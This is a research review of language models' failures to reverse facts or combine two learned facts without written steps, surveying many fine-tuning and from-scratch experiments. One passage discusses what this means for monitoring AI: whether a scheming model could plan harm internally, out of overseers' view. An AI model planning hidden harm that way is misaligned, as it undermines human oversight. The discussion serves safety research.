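Models trained on sentences that put the name before the description could pick the right name from a list, but they could almost never produce it. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that the name and the description refer to the same person, and that they fail to produce the name because they have trouble recalling facts backward.

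As with the multiple-choice question about Oasis, however, the second row has a simpler explanation. A model can recall the description of each person on the list and look for a match, without going from the film to its director. Success with both names in the prompt shows that the model can use the trained fact to check a proposed answer, but not that it can produce the name from the description alone.

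A model could also choose the name that most often appeared with the description. Lin and colleagues reply that this strategy would work equally well for facts stated with the description first, but the models scored near chance on those. This is a good argument that co-occurrence is not the whole explanation.

The third row is stranger, because the models could answer an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but only guessed when the right name was among the options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward starting from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, 70% to 100% of the facts began with a name. One model wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him over Uriah Hawthorne. Starting from a name doesn't help a model recall the fact if training has only taught it to go from descriptions to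 names.

The bias was hard to remove. Extending training from 3 to 20 epochs left accuracy near chance. Training on multiple-choice questions about other celebrities helped only with those celebrities. Lin and colleagues did not establish where the bias comes from or whether the best commercial models of the time had it.

The results mean that multiple-choice scores can be misleading in a reversal test. A model can choose the right answer without having made the reversal, and it can choose the wrong answer even when it readily states the fact in response to an open question.

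### One person in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the cause lies in how a model represents people and things. The model's lower layers recognize a name when it appears in the input, and its upper layers produce the name when it is the answer. In their account, the model fails to bind the representations used for these two tasks, so what it learns about Mary Stone as an answer does not carry over to Mary Stone as the subject of a question. Grosse and colleagues had proposed a similar division between layers.

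To test this, Wang and Sun first removed names altogether. They gave each entity a single learned representation and trained standard transformers to predict the second entity in each fact. For many of the entities, training included both directions, and for the rest it included only one. They scored the missing directions by mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = average of 1 / (rank of the correct answer)

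A score of 1 means the correct answer always came first. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, so the architecture can learn to reverse facts. These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance, because each is the best test score from any point in a very long training run.

The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and changing the model's depth made no difference. Accuracy recovered when they redesigned the model to predict its own internal representation of the answer instead of the tokens in the answer's name. This supports the binding explanation fairly directly, since the redesign forces both roles to share a representation.

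Similar names caused a second problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Suppose that recognizing two people, a and b, produces the internal activity patterns α and β. In a simplified layer, one training step changes the representation of a by

change in a = −η‖α‖² × gₐ − η(α · β) × g_b

Here η is the learning rate, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss for each person. The second term is zero only if the patterns don't overlap. When names share tokens, learning something about one person also shifts the model's representation of the other. In the redesigned model, accuracy fell as more people shared each first name and surname, and it fell to near zero in some deep versions when 20 people shared each name. A memory layer that keeps the names apart reduced this drop, but it did not help a standard model.

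Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to help their models by specifying where in the network an entity's representation would be, and that their memory layer assumes each person has only one name.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model can also pass a reversal test without binding the two roles together. In the models that passed, the internal state for a fact was no closer to the state for its reverse than expected for separate memories. A simple classifier also found no consistent change that turned one state into the other, although a more complex relation could exist. The models seem to have stored two separate facts instead of one that works in both directions.

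The training objective and the binding problem are probably parts of the same explanation. Next-token prediction doesn't train the model to go from the film to the director, and separate representations prevent it from using what it learned in the other direction. The bias toward names instead explains why results change when the options are in the prompt.

### Where the finding stands in 2026

The basic experiment still gives the same result. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B by ordinary next-token prediction, and its reverse accuracy was near zero. They also trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 abstract facts and left out only 200 reversals, so the data included thousands of facts in both orders. This model also failed on the reversals that were left out. Wang and Sun's models succeeded on a similar task, perhaps because they were trained on more entities or for longer.

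The strongest claims about the reversal curse have not held up. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period," and blamed left-to-right training. Wang and Sun's abstract models and Ma and colleagues' added sentences are counterexamples. A narrower finding has held up, that ordinary training on names and descriptions in one order does not enable a model to recall the fact in the reverse order.

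Evidence on the largest models is less direct. In the test of Wikipedia facts by Calderon and colleagues, models did worse on reverse questions, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer questions in both directions about most of the facts, even without reasoning first. The test defined "reverse" by the order in one Wikipedia article, and the models may have been trained on other texts that give many of the facts the other way around, a weakness the celebrity test shared.

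Reasoning before answering helped most with reverse questions and obscure facts. A model that can't directly name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still find him by listing several actors and recalling each one's mother until a name matches. A reversal test on a current model therefore needs hidden reasoning switched off, because otherwise a correct answer may come from a series of forward lookups.

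## Two-hop tests and the dispute over the two-hop curse

A two-hop test requires a model to recall two facts in their usual direction and use the answer to the first lookup as the start of the second, whereas a reversal test requires it to recall one fact in an unfamiliar direction. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, reported that models trained on two invented facts completely failed to combine them without written steps. They named the failure after the reversal curse and suggested that both might reflect a fundamental limitation of language models. They have since dropped that suggestion, but the original result still stands.

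### Two invented facts

The training data includes two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the 693 invented triplets. These examples should encourage a model to learn a general way to link two facts. But a model can also fit them by memorizing the birthplace of each person's spouse as 450 separate facts, so only the 243 held-out triplets show whether it has learned to combine facts.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They answered held-out two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer immediately.

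The loss showed no partial learning either. For Llama and Qwen, it stayed nearly identical on correct and shuffled cities throughout training.

The success with written steps shows that the models had learned both facts and understood the question. It also makes a lack of practice a less likely explanation for the failure of immediate answers. In a further test with Llama, the researchers removed the written-step demonstrations, and then all the two-hop demonstrations. Both changes made the model worse at answering with written steps, but its immediate answers were at chance every time. The model had evidently learned nothing from the 13,500 demonstrations of immediate answers (30 for each of the 450 triplets) that it could apply to a new couple.

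### Two attempted fixes

A model's layers run in a fixed order, so it can't return to an earlier layer within one forward pass. Suppose training stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20. By the time the model identifies Hay as Russ's spouse, it has already passed the layer that stores Hay's birthplace.

Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50%. But this estimate assumes that facts spread evenly over the layers. If fine-tuning puts all new facts in the same few layers, the order could be wrong almost every time.

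The researchers therefore controlled the order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally every layer on the two-hop demonstrations. They ran this sequence twice to limit forgetting. A comparison model went through the same stages with every layer trained throughout. Controlling the order slightly lowered the loss on held-out questions, but the loss remained close to chance. Training in stages also made the models worse at recalling the single facts, which weakens the test somewhat.

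In the other attempt, the researchers rewarded the model for identifying the bridge entity internally:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss applied to the internal state after layer 10 of 32, at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse". One version trained this state to predict the word "Hay", and another trained it to resemble the model's input representation of "Hay". The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on held-out ones. The model had memorized the bridge for each training question but could not find new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not improve. The researchers acknowledge that the bridge loss rewarded the model only for finding Hay, not for using it in the next lookup.

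### When the model sees both facts together

Llama did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. It also beat chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, shuffled among the facts from ten other triplets.

Neither success shows that a model can combine facts it learned separately. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall either one. Newer models are very good at combining facts from the prompt. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off did so with up to three facts at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall two real facts from memory, they succeeded on only 37% to 64% of questions, although they had learned every fact involved.

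In an online discussion of the revised paper, a participant objected that a model trained on a shared document may only learn to associate Russ with Showing. One of the researchers sympathized with the view that the result "probably doesn't count as true reasoning" and wished the team had compared the right city with the others in the document.

The participant then repeated the version in which facts about three other couples separate the two premises. One run reached about 25%, compared with a reported average of about 5%, and the participant took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. The researcher replied that results varied a lot between seeds. A single good run is weak evidence, but it suggests that results differ a lot between models trained in the same way, which the reported average doesn't show.

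### One invented fact and one real fact

In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues add the experiment that changed their minds. It adapts the test in which Feng and colleagues asked about the language of John Doe's city. Balesni's team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on their 17 datasets about invented people such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose favorite programming language is Scala. The training data contained no two-hop demonstrations. The team then asked the model questions such as "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?"

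Across 63 question types, the model answered about 20% of questions correctly without writing out its steps, compared with close to zero when both facts were invented. Its loss on the correct answers was also well below its loss on shuffled answers. The researchers call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because nobody could have written about Nadia's favorite language before the experiment.

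A later replication makes the result look less certain. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the test on 1,380 questions and also reported the score before training.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 9% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With the better version of the bridge loss | 22% | 20% |
| With Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
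| Asked directly about the real thing, such as Scala | 67% | 66% |

An untrained model can get 8% or 9% by guessing, for instance because some answers are common or a name suggests a country. Compared with that baseline, ordinary fine-tuning added 9 points for Llama but only 2 for Qwen, and the Qwen gain could be noise. Shi trained with LoRA, so the replication is not exact. Still, the evidence in this test that models can combine a new fact with an old one after ordinary fine-tuning comes mainly from Llama.

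The two papers also describe similar numbers in opposite ways. Balesni and colleagues treat 20% accuracy as a success because it is above chance, while Shi treats 17% as the two-hop curse because the model could answer 67% of questions when they named the real thing. Both descriptions are fair, since latent two-hop reasoning seems to occur in this setting but fails on most of the questions for which the model knows both facts.

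The wording of the questions may contribute to the difference between the two tests. In "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?", the first sentence describes only the bridge, so the model can identify it before it processes the second question. The question about Russ's spouse is one short sentence. Asking both kinds of question in both forms would show whether the wording matters.

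### How the conclusion changed

The original result is the same in both versions of the paper, but the researchers interpret it very differently.

| | *The Two-Hop Curse*, November 2024 | *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | Chance | Chance |
| One invented and one real fact | Not tested | About 20% |
| Main conclusion | Models lack a general ability for latent two-hop reasoning | Models have the ability, but experiments can hide or exaggerate it |
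| Lesson for supervising AI | Models may need to write out their plans, where people can read them | Researchers should test directly whether monitoring catches harmful behavior |

The first version called the result a "complete failure". It also cited tests on real facts, in which models that answered without writing out steps got no answers right in more than half of the question categories. The researchers speculated that the successes in other categories came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining. If so, a model could combine only facts that people had already written about together.

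This mattered for safety because a model that can't link two facts internally would have trouble planning something harmful without writing the plan down. Balesni and colleagues suggested that such a limit might make agents easier to oversee and hidden goals less dangerous. The semi-synthetic result undermines that suggestion, since Nadia and Scala had never appeared together with Scala's release year in training. In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues also point out that a scheming model might have the facts it needs in its prompt, so trivia questions are a poor guide to what it could work out.

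In the discussion, one of the researchers warned against reading the new result as proof that latent reasoning "just works", and called such reasoning unreliable. The researcher also hesitated to draw conclusions about monitoring agents, because the experiments used simple questions and older models, and the team had no clear explanation of the results.

Another participant thought the paper went too far in urging researchers to move beyond two-hop questions, because basic findings like the reversal curse had been very informative. The researcher agreed that the team might have "over-updated a bit" when it expected a similar finding and got a messier one.

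The revised paper leaves open how the ability changes with model size. Newer models do much better on real facts. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of one set of two-hop questions without written steps, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. That makes a fundamental limit on two-hop reasoning unlikely, but it doesn't show whether newer models could combine two facts learned by fine-tuning.

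### A mismatch between Hay as an answer and Hay as a subject

Balesni and colleagues propose an explanation similar to the one Wang and Sun give for the reversal curse. The internal state that leads the model to output "Hay" may not work as the start of another lookup. When the model writes out the steps, it avoids this problem because it can then read the name as text.

It is less clear why the mismatch would not affect Scala, which the model also learned to produce as an answer. When a participant in the discussion asked about this, one of the researchers replied that they had no good explanation. Their best guess was that a bridge entity has to appear in many facts, both as a subject and as an answer, or in other two-hop questions. Hay appears in just two facts, while Scala appears in many contexts in a model's training data.

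Another participant tested a version of this idea with groups of six items, such as a country, a color and an animal. Six items form 30 ordered pairs. After training on 12 of these pairings, a small Pythia model could correctly match items for the other 18. This informal experiment was not a two-hop test, but it supports the idea that a model connects items more easily when it has seen each one in several relationships.

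A more controlled study suggests that success on two-hop questions depends on how the model learned the second fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on abstract symbols. The models learned every fact individually, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop examples, even when the first fact had not. They always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

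Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that the upper layers never learn to look up facts about an entity that the lower layers have found. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word.

This fits both of Balesni and colleagues' main results. The held-out birthplaces, such as Hay's, never appeared in a two-hop example, so the model had no practice using them as a second step. Facts about Scala probably appeared that way in pretraining, for example in text about who created "the language used for Spark". The fact about Nadia was new, but it was the first step, which the small models could handle.

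*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) supports the related idea that a model has to learn a fact twice, once to use it as the first step and once to use it as the second. The researchers compared how much information models of different sizes could store. The results were roughly what they expected if immediate two-hop answers required two copies of each fact and answers with written steps required only one. But the models' storage capacity did not quite match the published figure the comparison relied on, so the evidence is indirect.

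One of that study's researchers wrote in the discussion that, with invented data, the first fact had to appear as the first step in other two-hop questions, and the second fact as the second step. The semi-synthetic test seems to conflict with this, because Nadia's favorite language never appeared in a two-hop question during training. Pretraining on hugely varied text may have made Llama more flexible about the first step than a small model would be.

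Feng and colleagues propose that models acquire this flexibility in pretraining, when they read the implications of facts they already know. Their theory predicts that a model learns from an implication only if it has learned the fact first, and their experiments confirmed this. Balesni and colleagues mixed facts and demonstrations together. In the discussion, one of them recalled trying the facts first and then the demonstrations, without success, and a participant who tried the same thing also failed. Teaching the facts first is evidently not enough to get a model to combine two invented facts, at least with this little data.

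### Whether models lack the skill or the right kind of fact

Another explanation is that the model stores the facts well enough but has not learned to reason with them, in which case practice should help. In the experiment on invented couples, 450 demonstrated triplets did not help. However, each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop question, which may have made memorizing the answers easier than learning a method.

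Shi uses knowledge editing to make a stronger case against this explanation. For instance, a model learns that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and then has to name the official language of her country of citizenship. The correct answer is now Latvian, which the model has to work out by combining the new fact with what it had already learned about Latvia.

Shi argues that fine-tuning stores "Latvia" as a word to output, but the next lookup requires a representation of the country that the model can reason with. The proposed method, LEGIBLE, adds a loss term that trains the model to represent the phrase "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" in nearly the same way as the original model represents the name "Latvia". The training includes no two-hop questions.

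The table gives accuracy on 213 questions of this kind. A reply counted as correct if it contained the answer anywhere. For the figures in parentheses, the answer had to appear in the first clause, and the reply could not name the bridge entity or the old answer.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before editing | 54% (35%) | 51% (30%) | 52% (37%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% (15%) | 30% (11%) | 30% (21%) |
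| CaKE | 27% (14%) | 34% (18%) | 31% (20%) |
| LEGIBLE | 71% (50%) | 62% (45%) | 63% (53%) |

CaKE, an earlier method, adds practice reasoning questions that another language model writes for each new fact. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if the models only needed practice. The models could also combine their original facts about half the time, so they already had some of this skill before any editing.

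The wrong answers fit Shi's explanation too. After learning that Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave her country's official language as "Latvia". After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, it named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. In the first case it stopped at the bridge entity, and in the second it used the old bridge entity. Depending on the model and method, 25% to 56% of the errors after ordinary fine-tuning or CaKE were the bridge entity itself.

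LEGIBLE's success shows that a model can use a new fact as the first step if training stores it suitably. It is weaker evidence that the model finds the bridge entity without help, because training directly ties a description of the bridge to the right internal state. But the model has not just memorized particular phrases. About three-quarters of the test questions described the bridge in words that matched no training description, and accuracy on them was about the same.

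The 30% score for ordinary fine-tuning may also be too high. On 31 of the 213 questions, the answer appeared as a word in the training text, for example when a paraphrase mentioned "which Asian country" and the question asked for a continent. Without those questions, ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy falls to between 20% and 22%, while LEGIBLE still scores between 57% and 66%.

These results concern a different problem from the Russ and Hay test, in which both facts are invented. The model already had extensive knowledge of Latvia before editing, so LEGIBLE has a rich internal state to copy. The model has no comparable knowledge of Hay, and the fact about Hay's birthplace is new. Editing also makes the new fact compete with an old one, whereas the model had learned no earlier spouse for Russ. Shi's results may therefore explain why models so rarely succeed on the semi-synthetic test, but they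 do not show that the same method would let a model combine two invented facts.

### Two-hop questions that end in the trained word

The usual score for knowledge editing does not show this failure. Shi examined 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a standard benchmark, and found that in 241 of them the answer was the same word the model had been trained to produce.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the statement that the writer Neil Gaiman is a citizen of New Zealand. To answer "What is the capital of Neil Gaiman's country?", it has to use New Zealand as a bridge to Wellington. The answer to "Which country is the author of *Coraline* a citizen of?" is "New Zealand" itself, which the model was trained to output. Models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of questions of the second kind correctly, compared with about 30% of the first kind.

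The mix of questions largely determines the overall score. With accuracies of 81% and 30%, the 300 questions give

(241 × 0.81 + 59 × 0.30) / 300 ≈ 0.71

which matches the 71% that Shi reports for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 7B. If half the questions had been of each kind, the same model would have scored about 56%.

A question whose answer is the trained word can still require two facts, since the model has to know who wrote *Coraline*. But fine-tuning on a single fact can make the model give the new answer for other subjects too. Shi asked about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship, using questions the models had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Afterward, the models got only 26% to 42% of them right. If a model now says "New Zealand" for many writers, it can answer the *Coraline* question correctly without identifying Gaiman.

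AlphaEdit disturbed other facts much less than ordinary fine-tuning did, preserving 93% to 99% of the answers about other subjects. But models edited with it correctly answered only 6% to 12% of two-hop questions in which the edited fact was the second step. Shi attributes the low scores to AlphaEdit tying a new fact to its subject's name, which these questions never mention. The contrast suggests that spillover accounts for some of the high scores after ordinary fine-tuning.

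LEGIBLE also has some spillover, preserving 46% to 66% of the answers about other subjects. In the semi-synthetic test, one model learns different favorites or workplaces for 20 people at once. A general shift toward one answer could not raise accuracy on all of them, so Llama's 49% on that test is better evidence for the method than its score on single edits.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models knew about 4% to 6% of these facts before fine-tuning and recalled at least 97% afterward. For example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then had to say which drug targets genes expressed in embryos. Accuracy on questions of this kind was only 5% to 18%.

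In the other kind, the model learned that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and also the drug Propiolactone, then had to name a protein that carries both. Accuracy was 77% to 98%. The model can recall ALB from either drug alone, so one lookup is enough. Dai and colleagues likewise attribute the high scores to the overlap between the test answers and the trained ones.

Scores on the embryo question are low but above zero, although both facts were new to the models. The genes and drugs are real, so a model may already have learned other things about them. That would place this test between one with two invented facts and the semi-synthetic design. Dai and colleagues raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 by copying the model's own internal states from one layer to another, which suggests that the models had stored more than they could use.

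## Training small models from scratch

Nobody outside a company knows exactly what text its pretrained models were trained on, or how many examples of combining facts that text contained. Some researchers therefore train a small model from random starting values on text they generated themselves. They know every training sentence, so a model that reliably gives answers absent from the data must have inferred them somehow.

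A drawback of this method is that it is less realistic. The models are tiny by current standards, and their training data often consists of codes for entities and relations, with one token per code, instead of natural language. Training can also take thousands of passes through the same data.

### Long training and new combinations

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for most of this work. Its artificial world has 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts that link it to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. In training, 5% of these facts appeared only on their own (isolated facts), and the other 95% also appeared in two-hop examples (practiced facts). The main experiment used 7.2 two-hop examples per practiced fact, or 273,600 in total.

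An eight-layer transformer fitted this data after about 14,000 updates, or 23 passes. At that point, its accuracy was at most 9.2% on new questions that combined two practiced facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and accuracy rose to almost 100%, a kind of delayed improvement called grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million updates.

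The improvement came sooner with more two-hop examples per fact, but enlarging the world at the same ratio made little difference. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. However, each practiced fact in this world leads to only about 19 others, so the model had already seen roughly 95% of the possible combinations.

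Wang and colleagues divided the facts rather than the entities, so nearly every entity was a bridge in some training example. Unfamiliar entities therefore can't explain the failure. In the Russ and Hay example, the model may have practiced going from Russ to Hay to Hay's employer and still be unable to go from Russ to Hay to Hay's birthplace.

Their explanation is that the second lookup takes place in later layers, which need their own copy of the fact. Storing that copy reduces the training loss only if the fact appears as a second step during training.

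A comparison task supports this. The model learned attributes such as age for 1,000 entities and had to say which of two was younger. After long training, it succeeded even with attributes it had never used in a comparison. Comparing ages requires looking up two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so both can use the same early layers. The difficulty is therefore specific to using the result of one lookup to start another.

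### Which of the two facts needs practice

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, extended the test to pairs with one isolated fact. Their models first memorized the training data, then learned to answer new combinations of practiced facts. Much later, the models succeeded when only the first fact was isolated but never when the second was, the same pattern as in the models of Zhang and colleagues. When the researchers removed some facts from the second position of the two-hop examples but kept them in the first, the models failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts as a second step.

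The models succeeded with isolated first facts when 80% of the facts were practiced, but not at 50% or 30%. Ye and colleagues argue that the models had not learned a general rule. They think an isolated fact about Russ happens to produce nearly the same internal state for Hay as practiced facts do, and the model has already learned to continue from that state.

These studies used abstract codes, but the failure also occurs in English. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) added a friend and an enemy to each of 100,000 invented biographies modeled on those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They pretrained models on all the biographies and on two-hop statements about one of two groups of people, then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people in that group.

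They tried nine kinds of added text. Two-hop accuracy on the second group never exceeded 2%, even when the model recalled 97% of the single facts. Two-hop accuracy reached 76% on members of the first group who were left out of the fine-tuning. The pretraining text already contained two-hop statements about these people, so the models may have recalled some of the answers, which makes the score weaker evidence of reasoning.

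### How much data the models need

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many more training examples a model needs as the number of reasoning steps grows. Their larger world has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

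| Facts per question | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy on three-fact questions rose abruptly, from 4.9% with 100,000 training questions to 94.6% with 200,000. An experimenter who used only the smaller set would have concluded that the model can't do the task.

Training took so much data mainly because the relations could be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in the four-fact questions, 20,000 examples were enough. Teaching the shorter questions first also considerably reduced the data needed, while mixing short and long questions helped only a little.

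All of these results concern practiced facts. In the two-hop data, each possible second fact appeared in about ten training questions on average. The results therefore show what it takes to learn a method for practiced facts, but not that more data would extend the method to isolated ones.

### Two worlds with no shared entities

Zhang and Chen separated practiced and isolated facts more strictly. They built two graphs that share 50 relations but no entities, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data contained all 10,000 single facts, plus 10,000 two-hop sentences about the first graph only. The main test consisted of 2,000 two-hop questions about the second graph, where guessing an entity at random would be right 0.2% of the time.

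Three existing designs, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and two looped transformers, each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly. The looped transformers run the same four layers twice, so they could in principle use one stored copy of a fact for both steps.

This is weak evidence of a general limit, because all three also scored below 32% on new questions about the first graph. They had not learned to combine facts well even on the graph where they had practice. The training data had only two two-hop sentences per fact in that graph, and Zhang and Chen note that looped models in other studies have succeeded with about 6.8 and 12.6 per fact. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 per fact, and their looped model answered 84% of questions with two isolated facts, and 66% when the facts came from Wikidata and the text was in ordinary language. However, they split the data by fact, not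 by entity.

Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model turns its prediction of the bridge entity into the representation it uses when it reads that entity's name, and the second pass starts from that representation. This resembles a one-word chain of thought that never appears in the output.

The table shows accuracy on the second graph as a range across seeds. The peak is the best average over 250 passes, and the final score is the average over the last 500 of 3,000.

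| Variant | Answer only, peak | Answer only, final | Every token, peak | Every token, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H (4 seeds) | 99–100% | 96–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q (4 seeds) | 78–91% | 6–56% | 55–85% | 2–23% |
| Baton-Q₀ (6 seeds) | 98–100% | 96–100% | 50–98% | 14–86% |

Training on every token creates a conflict for Baton-H. After the words "Russ's spouse's", the model has to identify Hay, but the loss also trains it to predict the next word, "birthplace", from the same internal state. When the researchers removed only that prediction from the loss, accuracy peaked between 81% and 98% in all four seeds, then fell to between 1% and 13%. The conflict therefore explains why Baton-H never learned the task, but not why accuracy fell after peaking.

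Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by finding the bridge in a separate stream of computation that has no prediction target of its own. Its accuracy still declined. It continued to recall every individual fact about the second graph and usually found the right bridge, but it failed at the second step.

This may be partly because the training set contains only some of the possible sentences, so the model learns accidental patterns in the order of relations. Zhang and Chen removed these patterns by replacing the actual next words with idealized probabilities. Final accuracy averaged 58%, compared with 49% for ordinary training and 99% for answer-only training. When they also stopped training on the words before the answer in two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. Predicting those words therefore causes the decline in this version of the experiment, but the researchers don't know how.

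### Why the loss and the stopping time are part of the finding

Experimenters who train Baton-Q₀ on the same sentences can reach different conclusions depending on the training method and when they stop. With answer-only training, the model combines isolated facts almost perfectly. With every-token training, it does so fairly well at its peak, but in some runs poorly by the end of training. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, longer training improved performance, so stopping early would have led them to report a failure on new combinations that the model later mastered.

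Any claim that a design can or can't combine facts therefore has to include which tokens the loss covered and how long training lasted. Peak scores also overstate performance, as does the best of several seeds.

Factors other than the loss also affect the results. With another common method of encoding word positions, Baton-Q₀ ended between 61% and 96% even after answer-only training. Two-hop learning is also possible when training on every token. Yao and colleagues trained that way and reached nearly 100% on new combinations of practiced facts.

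### Measuring whether models store facts twice

If a model needs a separate copy of each fact for the second step, learning to answer two-hop questions should take up more of its storage. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, tests this prediction using an earlier estimate that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

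Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to other people. Specifying one person takes log₂ N bits, so a model needs about

one copy of each fact: N × R × log₂ N bits

two copies: 2 × N × R × log₂ N bits

every two-hop answer separately: N × R² × log₂ N bits

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, this comes to roughly 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would need about 85,000, 170,000 or 1.4 million parameters. (These figures leave out the people's names and properties such as birth city.)

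The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about up to 250,000 invented people. When the models answered immediately, the amount they learned best fit the assumption that they stored two copies of each fact. When they wrote out the steps, the amount was closer to a single copy, as expected.

The main weakness is the estimate that models can store 2 bits per parameter. In comparable runs on one-hop questions, the researchers measured only about 1.6. If 1.6 is the true limit, a model that seems to hold nearly 2 bits per parameter when each fact is counted twice must be storing some facts in less space than that count assumes. A direct search of the models' internal states also failed to distinguish models that combined facts from models that had memorized the answers.

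The tests of new questions are better evidence that the models store two copies of each fact. Without written steps, the models failed whenever a question used a fact in a position where it had not appeared in training. This was true of both the first and second positions, which conflicts with Ye and colleagues' finding that models succeeded late in training when the first fact was isolated. The EleutherAI models were much smaller and close to their storage limits, which may explain the difference.

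Limited storage can also stop a model from learning to combine facts. In runs with four relations, the training data had ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, so memorizing a two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as learning a single fact. The small models used their storage to memorize separate answers and never learned to answer new questions.

### Right answers without two lookups

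Researchers who control the training text can rule out memorized answers, but not every shortcut. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts and trivial statements that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Hay is Hay", with no two-hop examples. The models then answered two-hop questions almost perfectly in the simplest world, where each person had only one relation that could serve as a first step. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of such relations rose to nine.

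Even a model that only adds up a contribution from each word in the question, with no second stage for looking anything up, succeeded in the simplest case. The added statements make "Hay" raise the scores of both "Hay" and "Showing". Training favors compact solutions, so "Russ", which has to raise the score of "Hay", comes to raise the score of "Showing" too. The training data didn't state where Russ's spouse was born, so the answer is an inference from the data, but the model formed a direct link from Russ to Showing during training instead of recalling two facts in turn.

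Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models something similar, because they learn to copy and restate text. If so, models trained from scratch on bare facts may fail partly because they lack an ability that any ordinary language model has.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter knows | Every training sentence | Only the added sentences |
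| Practice at combining facts | Set by the experimenter | Unknown, possibly extensive |
| Text | Usually codes or templates | Ordinary language |
| What a failure may mean instead | Too little data, too small a model or too short a run | Poorly stored facts or unsuitable training settings |

Some evidence suggests that models store facts in the same way under both methods, which would make the comparison simpler. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, stay fairly stable while it learns new facts in fine-tuning. The model therefore seems to handle new facts with the mechanisms it already has.

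He, Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026). They took looped models trained from scratch to combine facts and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts. The models could use a new fact almost immediately as the first step of an inference, but not as the second, even though they identified the right bridge entity. Facts added by fine-tuning thus had the same limitation as isolated facts in the original training.

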